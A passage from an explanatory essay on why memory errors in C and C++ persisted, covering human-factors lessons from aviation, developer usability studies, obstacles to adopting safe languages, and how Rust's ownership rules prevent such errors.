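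In the same chart, two kinds of heap error, heap corruption and use-after-free, rose from a combined 47 cases to 228. So although one kind of error had nearly vanished, memory errors still made up about 70 percent of the vulnerabilities Microsoft patched and listed in the public CVE catalogue, roughly the same share as a decade earlier.

Google found a similar share in Chromium, the open-source project behind its Chrome browser. Chromium's *Memory safety* covers 912 security bugs since 2015 that were rated high or critical and affected the version of the browser released to ordinary users. It reports that around 70 percent were memory errors, and that half of those were use-after-frees. Google's *An update on memory safety in Chrome* (2021) dates the finding to 2020. Microsoft's figure includes less severe flaws, so the two percentages don't measure quite the same thing. Gaynor (2021) gives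 72 percent for Firefox.

These figures count only flaws that somebody found and the company fixed, so a change in the number may reflect more code or a more thorough search. They also don't measure harm. *Windows 10 Mitigation Improvements* (Weston, 2016) reports that in 2006 Microsoft patched 121 flaws that let an attacker run code remotely or gain extra privileges, and in 2015 it patched 414. The number known to have been used in attacks within 30 days of a patch fell from 24 to 18, after a peak of 61 in 2010, so the share fell from about 20 percent to about 4 percent.

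Weston credited mitigations, and he was probably right about much of the effect, although the count misses attacks that nobody detected. Miller found that many attackers had also switched to tricks such as phishing, in which they deceive a person into handing over a password. A company that judged its programme by the number of successful attacks could reasonably think the programme was working.

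But the mitigations were becoming harder to extend. Chrome runs risky code in sandboxes, separate processes with few privileges, so that an attacker who takes over one cannot easily reach the rest of the machine. Each process uses memory, and on Android phones, adding processes makes the system close other apps and tabs more often. Chromium's developers concluded that preventing bugs now took fewer resources than containing them. PortSwigger's *Exploit mitigation can only go so far* reported that after a talk by Miller in 2019, Ben Hawkes, who led a Google team that hunts for serious flaws, welcomed Microsoft's acceptance that mitigations and sandboxes alone would not solve the problem.

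### What 70 percent says about skill

The number of memory errors is better evidence against the argument that skilled programmers avoid them than the stable percentage is. If training had halved every kind of error, memory errors would still make up the same share of the total. By the categories in Miller's chart, Microsoft patched about 450 memory errors in 2019, 17 years after Gates's memo. Programmers with training, reviewers and some of the best tools available had still made these errors.

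If Microsoft had memory errors because it hired the wrong people or rushed them, the same would have to be true of Google and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. Chromium's developers also found that memory errors were spread evenly across their code, which would be unlikely if a few careless teams were responsible. Gaynor wrote in *A vulnerability by any other name* that the developers of such programs were not bad at their jobs but did "have a bad tool".

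Some of the errors are hard to blame on ignorance or carelessness. Microsoft's *We need a safer systems programming language* (2019) describes a flaw in its Edge browser. The programmer had correctly checked the length of a string, but a later line could change the string's size before the program copied it. Moving the check closer to the copy fixed the flaw, but anyone tidying the code could bring it back. In 2020, Miller told an audience that a researcher had recently found a memory error that Miller had introduced in 2016 into the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system.

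The figures do not show that training was useless, because nobody knows how many errors untrained programmers would have made in the same code. A few hundred flaws in many millions of lines may even reflect great skill. The figures also do not show how much a safer language would help, because measuring that requires a comparison with code written in one.

Gavin Thomas, a security manager at Microsoft, nevertheless wrote in July 2019 that a memory-safe language moves the burden of preventing these errors from the programmer to the language's developer. As a comparison, Thomas described braking and swerving for a squirrel on the way to work that day, and credited the car's anti-lock brakes with preventing a collision.

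## Where did the idea of fixing the tool instead of the person come from?

Thomas's point about anti-lock brakes has a long history outside computing. During the Second World War, American pilots of the B-17, the B-25 and the P-47 often landed safely and then raised the wheels when they meant to raise the flaps, the hinged surfaces that help a plane fly slowly. The term "pilot error" appeared more and more often in accident reports. In 1943 Alphonse Chapanis, the only psychologist at Wright Field in Ohio, got the job of finding out why the pilots kept making this mistake.

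Roscoe (1997), in *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology*, reports that Chapanis noticed the wheel and flap controls sat side by side, and that most were identical switches or nearly identical levers. On the C-47, a transport plane, the two controls were apart and worked differently, and its copilots never retracted the wheels by mistake after landing. The C-47's crews were presumably no more careful than anyone else, so the cockpit was the likelier cause. As a quick fix, a small rubber-tyred wheel was attached to the end of the wheel control and a wedge to the end of the flap control. Pilots of the modified planes stopped making the mistake. Roscoe wrote half a century later, partly from memory, and gives no accident counts, but the comparison between aircraft is still a good argument.

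After the war, two psychologists at the same field, Paul Fitts and Richard Jones, collected 460 accounts of errors in using aircraft controls. *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (Walsh, 2022) quotes their 1947 report on the custom they wanted to change, which made engineers responsible for preventing accidents due to faulty equipment and made the people who selected and trained pilots responsible for preventing accidents due to pilots' errors. Calling an accident "pilot error" therefore sent the problem to the training staff, and the cockpit's designers had no reason to hear of it. Fitts and Jones found that practically all pilots, whatever their experience or skill, sometimes made errors with the controls, and concluded that better design could make such errors much less frequent.

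The older habit of trying to fix the person survived. *Show Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes*, a newspaper article about a postwar Air Force study, reported that pilots used the wrong control in half the errors and confused the flaps and wheels in one in eight. Robert Garrett, an accident investigator at the Civil Aeronautics Board, concluded from this that pilots needed both standard cockpits and more training, which could cost $1,500 an hour in a large aircraft.

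### What the pilots' accounts could show

In the U.S. Air Force's *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947), Fitts and Jones also studied 270 errors in reading instruments. They asked pilots to describe in detail an error they had made or seen, and kept every account anonymous. In 36 cases, someone had misread the altimeter by 1,000 feet. To get the height, the pilot had to combine the readings of several pointers. Fitts and Jones thought that proper design could eliminate most reading errors, though only after a great deal of research.

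The accounts could not show how often each error happened, because pilots reported only what they remembered and were willing to describe, and pilots killed by an error could not report it themselves. Fitts treated the method as a way to find problems worth studying, and expected experiments to follow.

Fitts (1949), in *Psychological Aspects of Equipment Design*, also gave a mathematical reason to study the operator. Suppose the machine and the person each add some random error to a task, and the two are unrelated. The combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, so the larger source dominates. In Fitts's example the machine contributes 10 units and the person 50:

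- as things stand: √(10² + 50²) ≈ 51
- with a perfect machine: 50
- with the original machine and half the human error: √(10² + 25²) ≈ 27

Making the machine perfectly accurate reduces the total error by only 2 percent, while halving the human error nearly halves the total. Either training or a clearer dial might halve the human error. But Fitts wrote that psychologists had usually accepted the engineers' machines as finished and studied only how to help people adapt to them.

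The approach carried over at least partly to computers. *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) applied the original categories to errors in driving and in using computers. People made errors with the controls of cars and computers that were very similar to those pilots made, but the categories for errors in reading instruments did not fit as well.

The C functions `strncpy` and `strncat` have similar names but treat their limits differently, which makes them easy to confuse, like the two identical levers. `strncpy` never writes more bytes than its limit. `strncat`, which adds text to the end of a string, may write as many letters as its limit allows and then an end marker. If a programmer uses it to add "Maximilian" to an empty eight-byte buffer and sets the limit to eight, it writes nine bytes. The documentation explains the difference, but Van Oorschot objects that "words in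 documents do not stop errors from occurring" and argues that C needs library functions that can withstand human mistakes.

### Users and their passwords

In computer security, users were the first to benefit from this way of thinking. Many chose short passwords and wrote them down, and security departments concluded that they were careless. *Users Are Not the Enemy* (Adams and Sasse, 1999) examined that conclusion, drawing on 139 responses to a questionnaire and on 30 interviews at a technology company and a construction company. Half the questionnaire respondents said they wrote their passwords down, and the other half left the question blank.

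Much of this behaviour was a response to the rules. People who had to change their passwords every month wrote them down or picked something easy to guess. Staff at the technology company worked in teams and wanted to share passwords, but the company insisted on individual ones so that it could trace who had done what. Only one user had realised that it could do this, and that user carried out certain transactions under colleagues' passwords so that the colleagues would be blamed if anything went wrong.

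Users could still misjudge threats. One thought that a stranger was very unlikely to guess a wife's maiden name. Adams and Sasse wanted security departments to explain the threats to users as well as design better mechanisms, and they found that people at the construction company, where the dangers were obvious, took exemplary care of their own passwords. Schneier, in *Security Design*, had less faith in explanation and wanted designers to stop trying to fix the user and instead create "security that works, given (or despite) what people do".

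### Is the developer an enemy?

Programmers got less sympathy, since they were supposed to be experts. Security specialists always ask how an attacker might get around a new protection. In *The Developer is the Enemy*, Wurster and van Oorschot (2008) wanted them to also ask how developers might misuse it or never switch it on. Despite the title, they did not accuse developers of malice or even of unusual carelessness.

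Wurster and van Oorschot thought that teaching every developer to be a security expert was unrealistic, and the wrong goal even if it were possible. In one of their examples, a graphic artist lays out a website that displays text typed by visitors. If a visitor types malicious code, the page must display it as harmless text. The right way to do that depends on where the text appears, so the artist has to understand the attack. Wurster and van Oorschot remarked that nobody requires security experts to be artists. They proposed that the underlying software label text from visitors and flag any attempt to display it without first making it harmless.

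More broadly, Wurster and van Oorschot advised concentrating on the few people who write widely used libraries. A flaw in the design of `gets` had led to many vulnerable programs, so a better library could protect programmers who had never heard of the problem. Developers tend to choose whatever is easiest, so the secure function should be the easiest to use. Protections that worked without involving the developer, such as non-executable memory, had done more good than tools that developers had to remember to run. Wurster and van Oorschot also rejected passing the decision to the end user through approval boxes.

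They admitted that this approach had limits. Ending buffer overflows permanently would require making type-safe languages compulsory everywhere. Automatic protection can also fail if its designer does not know enough about the task. The web language PHP had a feature that altered quotation marks and similar characters in all incoming text, to stop attackers from slipping commands into a database. But the feature acted before it was clear where the text would go, and text shown on a web page needs different treatment from text sent to a database. Many developers wrote code to undo the protection.

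In *Developers are Not the Enemy!* (2016), the cryptographer Matthew Green and the usability researcher Matthew Smith objected to the attitude, common among designers of cryptographic libraries, that developers are experts and "should know better". This attitude had turned library designers and developers into adversaries. Green and Smith thought that designers should treat ordinary developers, not fellow cryptographers, as their main customers. Their earlier talk, *Developers Are Users Too*, had asked whether library designers needed methods from the study of human-computer interaction.

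The three papers agree more than their titles suggest. Adams and Sasse defend people who use passwords, and Green and Smith defend people who use programming libraries. Wurster and van Oorschot call the developer an enemy, but mainly want to protect developers and their customers from mistakes that a better tool could prevent. Their main difference from Green and Smith is that they emphasize taking dangerous choices away, while Green and Smith emphasize finding out what developers need.

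*Developers Are Neither Enemies Nor Users* (Das Chowdhury, Hallett and colleagues, 2021) gives a reason to worry about taking away too many choices. In one study it reviews, developers misused an interface for encrypted connections largely because it could not do what their programs required. They improvised, similarly to the office workers with their passwords. Das Chowdhury and colleagues recommend that library designers work with developers and explain the assumptions behind their designs.

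### Testing developers

There is plenty of advice on designing safer libraries. *Don't forget your classics* (2021) traces it back through 45 years of earlier work, but Das Chowdhury and colleagues note that little of the advice has strong empirical evidence behind it. Experiments with developers began to provide such evidence in the 2010s.

In *You Get Where You're Looking For* (2016), Yasemin Acar and colleagues tested how the sources programmers consult affect the code they write. They gave 54 Android developers, both students and professionals, short programming tasks that involved security or privacy. Some could use only the official documentation, some only books, and some only Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. The rest could use anything. The Stack Overflow group wrote less secure code than the documentation and book groups, but the documentation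 group produced less code that worked than the Stack Overflow group. Only 17 percent of the 139 Stack Overflow discussions that participants visited contained secure code samples.

A developer with a deadline therefore has a reason to prefer the less secure source, because the employer can see whether the code works but not whether it is secure. Telling developers to read the manual does not remove that reason, but adding secure, working examples to the manual might.

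Simpler libraries help, but not always enough. In *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs*, Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) had 256 Python developers carry out encryption tasks with one of five libraries. Libraries designed for simplicity offered fewer chances to choose an insecure setting. Yet some developers still struggled because a library lacked good examples or did not help with related jobs such as storing keys. In 20 percent of the tasks where the code worked, the developer wrongly believed it was secure. Those developers had no reason to ask for help, and ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem because the code worked.

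In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), Alena Naiakshina and colleagues studied the effect of instructions by asking 20 computer science students to write the part of a website that registers users. A careful site stores only a scrambled version of each password, from which a thief cannot easily recover the original. The researchers told ten students to store the passwords securely and said nothing about security to the other ten. Half of each group used a programming framework with a ready-made tool for scrambling passwords, and the other half had to add the protection themselves.

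None of the ten students without the security instruction stored the passwords securely, even when the tool was available, while several of those with the instruction did. So instructions can work, and an employer who wants secure storage should ask for it. But a ready-made tool did not help students who did not think of using it. A framework that scrambled passwords by default would have protected the users of both groups. The experiment was small and included only students, so it is weak evidence of how often professionals make this mistake.

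### Heartbleed and the missing check

The Heartbleed flaw of 2014 shows how differently people can explain the same error. It was in a feature of OpenSSL that lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short piece of text and states its length, and the second sends the text back. An attacker could send four letters and claim to have sent 60,000. OpenSSL did not check the stated length against the message's actual size, so it returned the four letters followed by nearly 60,000 bytes of adjacent memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys.

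The copying function was `memcpy`, the one Drepper preferred, and the program took the attacker's word for the length.

The programmer was a volunteer and, at the time, a doctoral student in Germany. When the flaw became public, newspapers identified him, and he had to deny planting it. There is a case for blaming him, since he had helped write the technical specification for the feature, which requires programs to discard any message whose stated length is too large. But that also makes it unlikely that he left the check out of the code because he didn't know the rule. A more experienced OpenSSL developer reviewed his work and missed the omission too, and the flawed version was in use for about two years before anyone reported the problem.

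Other people asked why so much depended on these two. OpenSSL protected a large part of the world's web traffic, including that of very rich companies, but the project received about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time developer. Steve Marquess, who handled the project's finances, wrote that the mystery was why overworked volunteers had not missed such a bug more often. Within weeks the Linux Foundation had persuaded Google, Microsoft and other companies to pay for work on OpenSSL and similar projects.

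Blaming the volunteer could at best have made one person more careful. The money paid for more developers and review, which could catch other mistakes in the same library. But OpenSSL was still written in C, where another missing check would be just as dangerous if reviewers overlooked it.

### Reviews that do not punish

Fitts and Jones got frank accounts from pilots by keeping them anonymous. A company investigating last night's failure usually cannot keep people anonymous, because everyone knows who was on duty. Some software companies instead protect employees with a blameless postmortem, a written review that looks for the failure's causes in the system and does not punish individuals.

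John Allspaw, who ran technical operations at the online marketplace Etsy, explained the practice in *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture* (2012). Engineers who have contributed to an accident describe what they did and when, what they saw, and what they expected and assumed, without fear of punishment. Allspaw argued that if a company punishes an engineer for a mistake, others learn to keep quiet about the details of theirs. Managers then know less about how the work is really done, so they cannot correct the conditions that lead to mistakes, and more mistakes follow.

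Suppose an engineer means to erase a test database but erases the live one, because the two were open in identical windows. A review that looks for a culprit will probably end with a warning to be careful. In a blameless review, the engineer can safely admit to confusing the windows. The company can then give the windows different colours or require people to type a database's name before erasing it, which also helps other engineers avoid the mistake.

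Google described its version of the blameless postmortem in the book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016). Its teams decide in advance which events call for a postmortem, such as any data loss or a service interruption beyond a certain length, so that asking for one does not imply an accusation. The review must identify causes without condemning any person or team for bad behaviour. It also lists the repairs needed and assigns each one to someone. The book traces the practice to aviation and health care, where mistakes can be fatal.

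Neither text includes a controlled comparison between companies that punish mistakes and companies that don't. The case against punishment is based on experience and on the plausible claim that frightened people hide things.

One objection to blamelessness is that it removes accountability. If nobody can get into trouble, a lazy engineer has less reason to check which window is open, and customers who lost their data may feel that the company has excused itself. Allspaw replied that engineers at Etsy were still accountable, because they had to explain their mistakes and help colleagues avoid them. That obligation is real, but it would hardly be enough for someone who had erased the data out of spite.

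A just culture deals with such cases by reserving punishment for the worst conduct. The European Union's 2014 regulation on reporting aviation incidents defines it as a culture in which pilots, controllers and other front-line staff are not punished for actions that fit their experience and training, but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated. This definition would protect the engineer who confused two identical windows, but might not protect one who had switched off the confirmation step to save time after being warned of the danger.

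This protects employees from their employer, but it does not settle what the company owes its customers or whether managers should answer for leaving two databases in identical windows. Someone must also decide which violations deserve punishment, and a violation can look more reckless once people know how much harm it did. The office workers in Adams and Sasse's study knowingly broke a rule when they wrote down their passwords, but the rule required them to memorise a new one every month. The user who borrowed colleagues' passwords so that those colleagues would be blamed does not have that excuse.

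## Why did safe languages take so long to displace C and C++?

Safer languages were available all along. Lisp was a safe language around 1960, about when Hoare was adding bounds checks to ALGOL. Ada followed in 1980 and Java in 1995, and in the early 2000s researchers built safe versions of C. But developers kept writing operating systems, browsers and databases in C and C++.

### A safe language by order

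The US Department of Defense, then a dominant buyer of software, tried to choose the language its suppliers used, mainly to standardize its systems. By a common estimate, those systems used at least 450 languages and dialects, and only the original developer could maintain many of them. The department commissioned Ada, which also checks array bounds while a program runs. The department required Ada for new mission-critical software in 1983 and extended the rule to most of its other software in 1987.

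Suppliers only partly complied. According to the National Research Council's *Ada and Beyond* (1997), conventional programming languages accounted for most of the department's mission-critical code in 1994. Of that code, 33 percent was in Ada and 22 percent in C, which had never been on the list of approved languages. Projects were supposed to request a waiver to use another language. The authorities granted most requests but had approved only 31 since 1992, so the council concluded that many projects had ignored or manipulated the rule.

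Much of Ada's trouble came from poor early compilers and late vendor support. Usable compilers took several years to arrive, and the early ones were "large, slow, unreliable, and expensive". When a new processor came out, the C compiler usually came first and the Ada compiler often last. Companies sold ready-made components with a C interface, and an Ada interface might follow months or years later at a higher price.

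Few people learned Ada. Of more than 2,300 institutions worldwide that taught computer science, 285 offered a course in it. In the job advertisements of two large newspapers, Ada made up less than 3 percent of the references to languages and tools, while C and C++ each made up more than 23 percent. So an engineer who thought Ada was the best language for a missile could still sensibly prefer to gain experience in C++. These shortages reinforced one another, because compilers are expensive for a language with few users, and universities tend not to teach a language that employers don't ask for.

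The order itself caused resentment. Nextgov's *Report suggests DOD limit Ada use* (1996) called it "often unpopular", and an executive at a company that sold Ada tools told the trade journalist John Keller that relaxing it might reduce engineers' hostility to Ada.

Ada seems to have reduced errors. One of the best-documented comparisons the National Research Council found was a project with more than a million lines of Ada and C. The Ada code had 0.10 defects per 1,000 lines, and the C code had 0.68. Ada needed about 16 percent more lines for the same feature, but C still had 5.9 times as many defects after a correction for that difference. The comparison counted defects of every kind, and the programmers were unusually capable. Boeing, however, used Ada for 60 percent of the systems on its 777 airliner and found no correlation between a system's language and the number of problems in it.

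The council recommended keeping the requirement only for weapons and other warfighting software. Two of its committee members came from firms that sold Ada products, so hostility to the language is unlikely to explain the recommendation.

### Speed and control

Java had the commercial popularity that Ada lacked, but the council objected to using it in weapons because, with garbage collection, nobody could predict when a program would have to wait for memory. Suppose the software that steers an aircraft must respond within 10 milliseconds. If it normally takes two, but the garbage collector occasionally stops it for 50, it will miss some deadlines even though its average response is fast.

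Java was also slower than C on average. In *Cyclone*, Grossman, Hicks and colleagues (2005) found it about 6.5 times slower on a set of very small test programs, or about three times slower without two programs on which it did exceptionally badly. A sorting program that used 472 blocks of memory in C used 2,471 in Java. The researchers were promoting a rival language, and they warned readers to treat results from such tiny tests very cautiously.

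Safe languages were adopted sooner for some purposes than for others. In 2013, a reader of John Regehr's *Memory Safe C/C++* observed that Java had taken over web services but not browsers, compilers or databases. The reader thought performance was a large part of the reason, because Java makes it hard to lay out data compactly in memory.

Cyclone, the rival language, was designed to keep C's control over memory and add safety. *Cyclone* (Jim, Morrisett and colleagues, 2002) describes the language's main device, the "fat pointer". An ordinary C pointer holds only an address, while a fat pointer also holds the limits of the buffer it points into, so the program can check each access against them. This increases the pointer's size from four bytes to twelve on a 32-bit machine. Programmers declare a fat pointer by typing a question mark in place of C's asterisk.

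CCured, built at Berkeley around the same time, took existing C programs and worked out for itself which pointers needed checks. Condit, Harren and colleagues (2003), in *CCured in the Real World*, tried it on software that ran much of the Internet. Both teams measured the cost:

| Tool | Program | Running time (ordinary C = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclone | small web server | 1.02 |
| Cyclone | algebra program, the worst case in the main tests | 2.85 |
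| CCured | add-on modules for the Apache web server | 0.94–1.02 |
| CCured | file server | 1.01 |
| CCured | sendmail, a mail server | 1.46 |
| CCured | OpenSSL | 1.40, and 1.87 for one cipher |
| CCured | BIND, which looks up Internet addresses | 1.11–1.81 |

Memory-safety checks greatly slowed programs that calculate constantly, but barely slowed those that spend most of their time waiting for the network or the disk. The slowdown is therefore a good explanation for leaving an encryption library unprotected, but a poor one for a small web server.

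The checks also found out-of-bounds accesses in three of the test programs that Jim and colleagues converted to Cyclone, including one access that dated from the mid-1980s. In the web server, the faulty line was in the code that protected the password file.

### The code that already existed

By this time the Linux and Windows kernels and the main web servers were written in C. Moving a program to Java meant rewriting almost all of it. Moving one to Cyclone took far less work. About 8 percent of the lines in the test programs had to change, and almost a third of those changes only replaced an asterisk with a question mark. But Grossman and colleagues admitted that the work could still be "time-consuming and frustrating".

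Small departures from C caused more trouble than the designers of Cyclone expected. After finishing one case in a list of alternatives, a C program continues into the next unless the programmer tells it to stop, which is a common source of bugs. Cyclone at first reversed this rule. But anyone converting a C program to Cyclone had to inspect every such list, and the new rule went against C programmers' instincts, so the designers restored the old one.

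CCured required fewer changes, about 200 in the 105,000 lines of sendmail, but it had trouble with precompiled libraries. A protected program might pass a library a list of twelve-byte pointers, each holding an address and its limits. The library reads four-byte addresses, so it would mistake the first pointer's lower limit for the second address in the list. Programmers had to write "wrappers" to translate between the two formats, and one library function used by the file server needed a 70-line wrapper. Condit and colleagues later found a way to store the limits separately, which removed much of this work. In BIND, they also had CCured accept 380 type conversions that it could not verify, giving up some safety for speed.

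Condit and colleagues ran a protected version of OpenSSH on their own group's login server and noticed no difference in performance. They hoped wide adoption of such programs might slow the cycle of vulnerability reports and patches. Cyclone's developers have moved on to other work and no longer support it, according to its website, but Rust uses several of its ideas.

### Why nobody flipped the switch

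Ten years after the CCured experiments, Regehr, a computer scientist, was still asking why nobody used such protections in production systems if memory errors were harmful and solutions existed. He listed four possible answers. The slowdown might do more harm than the vulnerabilities. It might do less harm, but people might act as if it did more because they feel the slowdown immediately and the effects of the vulnerabilities later. The tools might not be ready. Or the reason might be inertia, since unsafe programs had been good enough 40 years earlier. Regehr wanted a major open-source system such as Ubuntu to turn on the best available protection by default and let people who needed the speed turn it off.

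The readers who replied had good evidence that the tools weren't ready. One said that a tool for Firefox would have to cope with millions of lines of C++, a custom memory allocator, assembly code, and engineers who tracked down slowdowns of 1 percent. A researcher who had helped build SoftBound+CETS, one of the most thorough tools, said that it was mostly one person's work and almost certainly could not compile Firefox or Chrome. SoftBound+CETS also roughly doubled running times. Universities reward new ideas more than the years of engineering needed to make an old one reliable, so it was unclear who would do that work.

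Another comment supported Regehr's suspicion that people misjudge the trade between speed and safety. Most people would probably refuse to give up half their speed for memory safety, but if their machines were already safe, they would probably also refuse to give up that safety for more speed. People tend to keep what they have, which for C programmers was speed.

Some readers rejected the premise. One wrote that "good memory safe code comes from good programmers" and compared people who chose C# to avoid memory errors to a kid at a tyre shop whom it would be foolish to trust with car repairs. Thomas had compared built-in safety to anti-lock brakes, but another reader likened it to a device that keeps cars at 15 miles an hour. A few blog comments cannot show how common this attitude was, but Jim and colleagues had encountered it too, writing in 2002 that the security community commonly regarded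 buffer overflows as "unprofessional and even downright sloppy".

### Who pays for the missing check

Regehr's second answer assumes that the same people pay both costs. In commercial software they usually don't. Suppose a company sells a program to 1,000 customers. Making it memory-safe would cost an extra $2 million. If the company leaves it as it is, attacks will eventually do $10 million of damage, of which the company bears $500,000 in repairs and lost sales:

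| | Company pays | Customers lose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe version | $0.5 million | $9.5 million | $10 million |
| Safe version | $2 million | $0 | $2 million |

The safe version saves $8 million overall, but it leaves the company $1.5 million worse off. The company would break even only if it bore a fifth of the damage. That share rises to about a third if the attacks come five years later and the company discounts future costs at 10 percent a year.

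Licence terms help keep the company's share low. Many licences supply software "as is", without a warranty, and exclude or cap the damages a customer can claim, as far as the law allows. The GNU General Public License, which covers Linux and the Cyclone compiler, has such terms. They are easier to defend when volunteers give their work away than when a company charges for its product.

The company could instead raise its price by $2,000 per customer. A customer who believed the program was safer would find this a bargain, because it would avoid an average loss of $9,500. But a rival that has changed nothing can also advertise its program as secure, and customers cannot tell the difference. A customer who thinks only one such claim in ten is true would pay at most $950 extra, which is too little for the honest company to recover its costs.

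This reasoning applies better to companies than to some of the other cases. The maintainers of glibc had no sales to protect. The Department of Defense bore many of the losses from its own bad software and wrote the rules for its suppliers, but those suppliers still delivered a lot of C code.

### What people who tried Rust found difficult

Rust, which reached version 1.0 in 2015, prevents memory errors without a garbage collector, so programmers no longer had to choose between safety and control. Studies of its users therefore show which obstacles to adoption remain when speed is less of a problem.

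Zeng and Crichton (2019), in *Identifying Barriers to Adoption for Rust through Online Discourse*, read 50 popular posts about Rust from two online forums, along with the leading comments. In the 18 posts that described using Rust or compared it with another language, the most common complaint was about compiler versions, followed by the borrow checker, the part of the compiler that enforces the memory rules. Six posts praised Cargo, Rust's tool for building programs and fetching libraries, and seven praised the prevention of run-time errors. Only one of the 50 posts directly described adding Rust to an existing system. Zeng and Crichton suspected that doing so was too difficult for most users, citing a Facebook project that at first could use no outside Rust libraries because the company had its own build system. They chose the posts partly by judgement and did not claim to have covered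 everything.

*The Usability of Advanced Type Systems* (Ferdowsi, 2023) reviews later research, including a study in which Fulton and colleagues interviewed 16 professionals who had tried to introduce Rust at work and then surveyed 178 more people. They found that the learning curve was the most serious barrier. A trial with 428 students suggests why. Students who could use an optional garbage collector in their Rust assignment were about 2.4 times as likely to finish as those who could not, and reported taking about a third of the time. The gap appeared only in the section of the task where several parts of the program had to share and change the same data. So garbage collection, which systems programmers had long refused, made a safe language easier to use.

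These studies mostly reached people interested enough to try Rust. A manager who rejected Rust after seeing the cost of rewriting ten million lines would not appear in them.

The obstacles looked different to government staff. In August 2024, three researchers met 14 practitioners from 10 US government agencies to discuss software supply chain security. Miller, Enck and colleagues (2025) reported in *S3C2 Summit 2024-08* that some participants wanted to move to languages like Rust but had no reliable tools for translating old code, and that translating it by hand often cost too much. They also worried about recruitment, training and performance, and some who worked on space systems thought that Rust produced more faults than C under high radiation. Some participants wanted clearer liability for software makers in the United States, where people mostly had to settle the question in court.

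By then, few people disputed the benefits. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025) reports that every participant at a similar meeting with industry the next month agreed that memory-safe languages could help. The reports do not give the number of people who shared each worry, and the participants at both meetings were already concerned with security.

Newer papers repeat several of the complaints. *Evaluating and Improving Automated Repository-Level Rust Issue Resolution with LLM-based Agents* (2026) still calls the learning curve a significant barrier, but it lists AI tools that repair compiler errors and translate C into Rust, so translation may be getting easier. *MISRust* (2026) covers safety-critical systems, whose makers often have to certify that their software follows approved rules. It compares Rust with an established set of these rules for C++ and finds that some have no direct equivalent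 in Rust, and that certifiers need explicit guidelines for unsafe code. It concludes that a lack of tools, standards and certification still holds Rust back, and that for now Rust is more likely to complement C and C++ in these systems than to replace them.

### Which causes mattered most

Existing code probably mattered most, because it was an obstacle in every case, though nobody has measured these causes against one another. Ada programs had to wait for interfaces to other companies' components, Java required a rewrite, CCured needed wrappers, and translating existing code was still too expensive for some US agencies in 2024.

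The next reason is the need for speed and control, which ruled out Java for much systems software. But this doesn't explain why people also left programs unprotected when checks would have slowed them by only 1 or 2 percent.

The importance of software companies' incentives is harder to judge. They may explain why so few companies paid to overcome the other obstacles, but the evidence here is mainly an argument about costs. The need for training and a shortage of staff slowed the adoption of every new language, though companies do train people when they expect to gain from it. Certification was decisive only in fields that require it. The evidence for professional pride is the weakest, consisting of a few comments and the impressions of people who were selling or designing alternatives.

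The belief that competent programmers can avoid overflows still contributed to delay in at least one case, the refusal to add `strlcpy` to glibc. The two largest obstacles, slower programs and the work of rewriting code, don't explain that refusal, because adding the function would not have slowed existing programs or forced anyone to rewrite them. It was refused partly because Drepper objected to its design and partly because he believed that correct programs always keep track of how long their strings are.

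The belief that professionals use C, and that safe languages are for people who cannot manage it, looks more like a later justification than a reason for choosing C. People had chosen it for its speed, its access to hardware and the code already written in it. The reader who mentioned the tyre shop also argued that thirty years of code had proved C and C++ to be "the best choice", but one could say that of any language used for that long.

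## What made the switch practical, and what has it achieved?

Rust met the need for speed and control by having the compiler track memory. Google avoided most of the work of rewriting existing code by leaving it in place and writing new code in safe languages.

### A use-after-free that does not compile

The earlier use-after-free, in which a program read Boris's record through Ann's old address, might look like this in Rust:

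```rust
let ann = String::from("Ann's record");
let old = &ann;
drop(ann);
let boris = String::from("Boris's record");
println!("{}", old);
```

Every value in Rust has exactly one owner, a variable whose lifetime determines when the program frees the value's memory. The first line makes `ann` the owner of Ann's record. The `&` in the second line lets `old` borrow the record, so the program can use `old` to read the record but not to free it. The third line passes the record to `drop`, which frees it. The system may then reuse the memory for Boris, and the last line would print whatever is there.

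A C compiler would normally build the equivalent program, perhaps with a warning. The Rust compiler rejects the Rust version with the message "cannot move out of `ann` because it is borrowed" and marks the last line as where the program still uses the record. The programmer can fix the error by printing the record before dropping it.

A second rule lets a program have either many references that only read a value or one that can change it, but not both at once. Suppose one part of a program holds the address of the third customer in a list while another part adds a customer. If the list has outgrown its space, the program copies it to a larger space and frees the old one, so the address now points to freed memory. Rust rejects this program because it changes the list while a reference into the list is still in use.

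Unlike a garbage collector, the Rust compiler works before the program runs, finding where each owner's lifetime ends and inserting the instruction to free the memory there. If the third line above were missing, the program would free Ann's record at the end of the block of code that created it. The program never stops for a collector, so the objection to Java in weapons software does not apply.

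However, the compiler also rejects some correct programs because it cannot prove them safe. The usual difficulty is data with no obvious single owner, as the students who did better with an optional garbage collector found. Programmers can attach a counter that tracks how many parts of the program are using such data and free it when the last one has finished, or reorganise the program. The ownership rules do not replace bounds checks, most of which still happen while the program runs.

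### Where a person must still be trusted

The compiler can't check some operations, such as writing to a hardware device at a fixed address or calling a library written in C. A programmer who needs one puts it in a block marked `unsafe`. The keyword permits a few extra operations and leaves most of Rust's checks on. The five lines about Ann, for example, would still not compile in an `unsafe` block.

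The `unsafe` keyword divides responsibility for memory errors. Programmers who write ordinary Rust can rely on the compiler to prevent them, while those who write an unsafe block must make sure that code is correct themselves. In C, the mistake could be on any line. Vander Stoep (2025) reports in *Rust in Android* that about 4 percent of the Rust code in Google's Android operating system is in unsafe blocks. Android has roughly five million lines of Rust, so Google still has to trust the programmer for about 200,000 of them.

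Programmers can also contain the risk. A library author might write one function that checks the length of a name and then copies it in an unsafe block. If the check is correct, other programmers who call that function from ordinary code cannot make it overflow. Wurster and van Oorschot gave similar advice in 2008, when they recommended concentrating on the few people who write widely used libraries. This approach also keeps part of "Trust the programmer", but limits that trust to marked places that a reviewer can find with a text search.

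### Safe languages for new code

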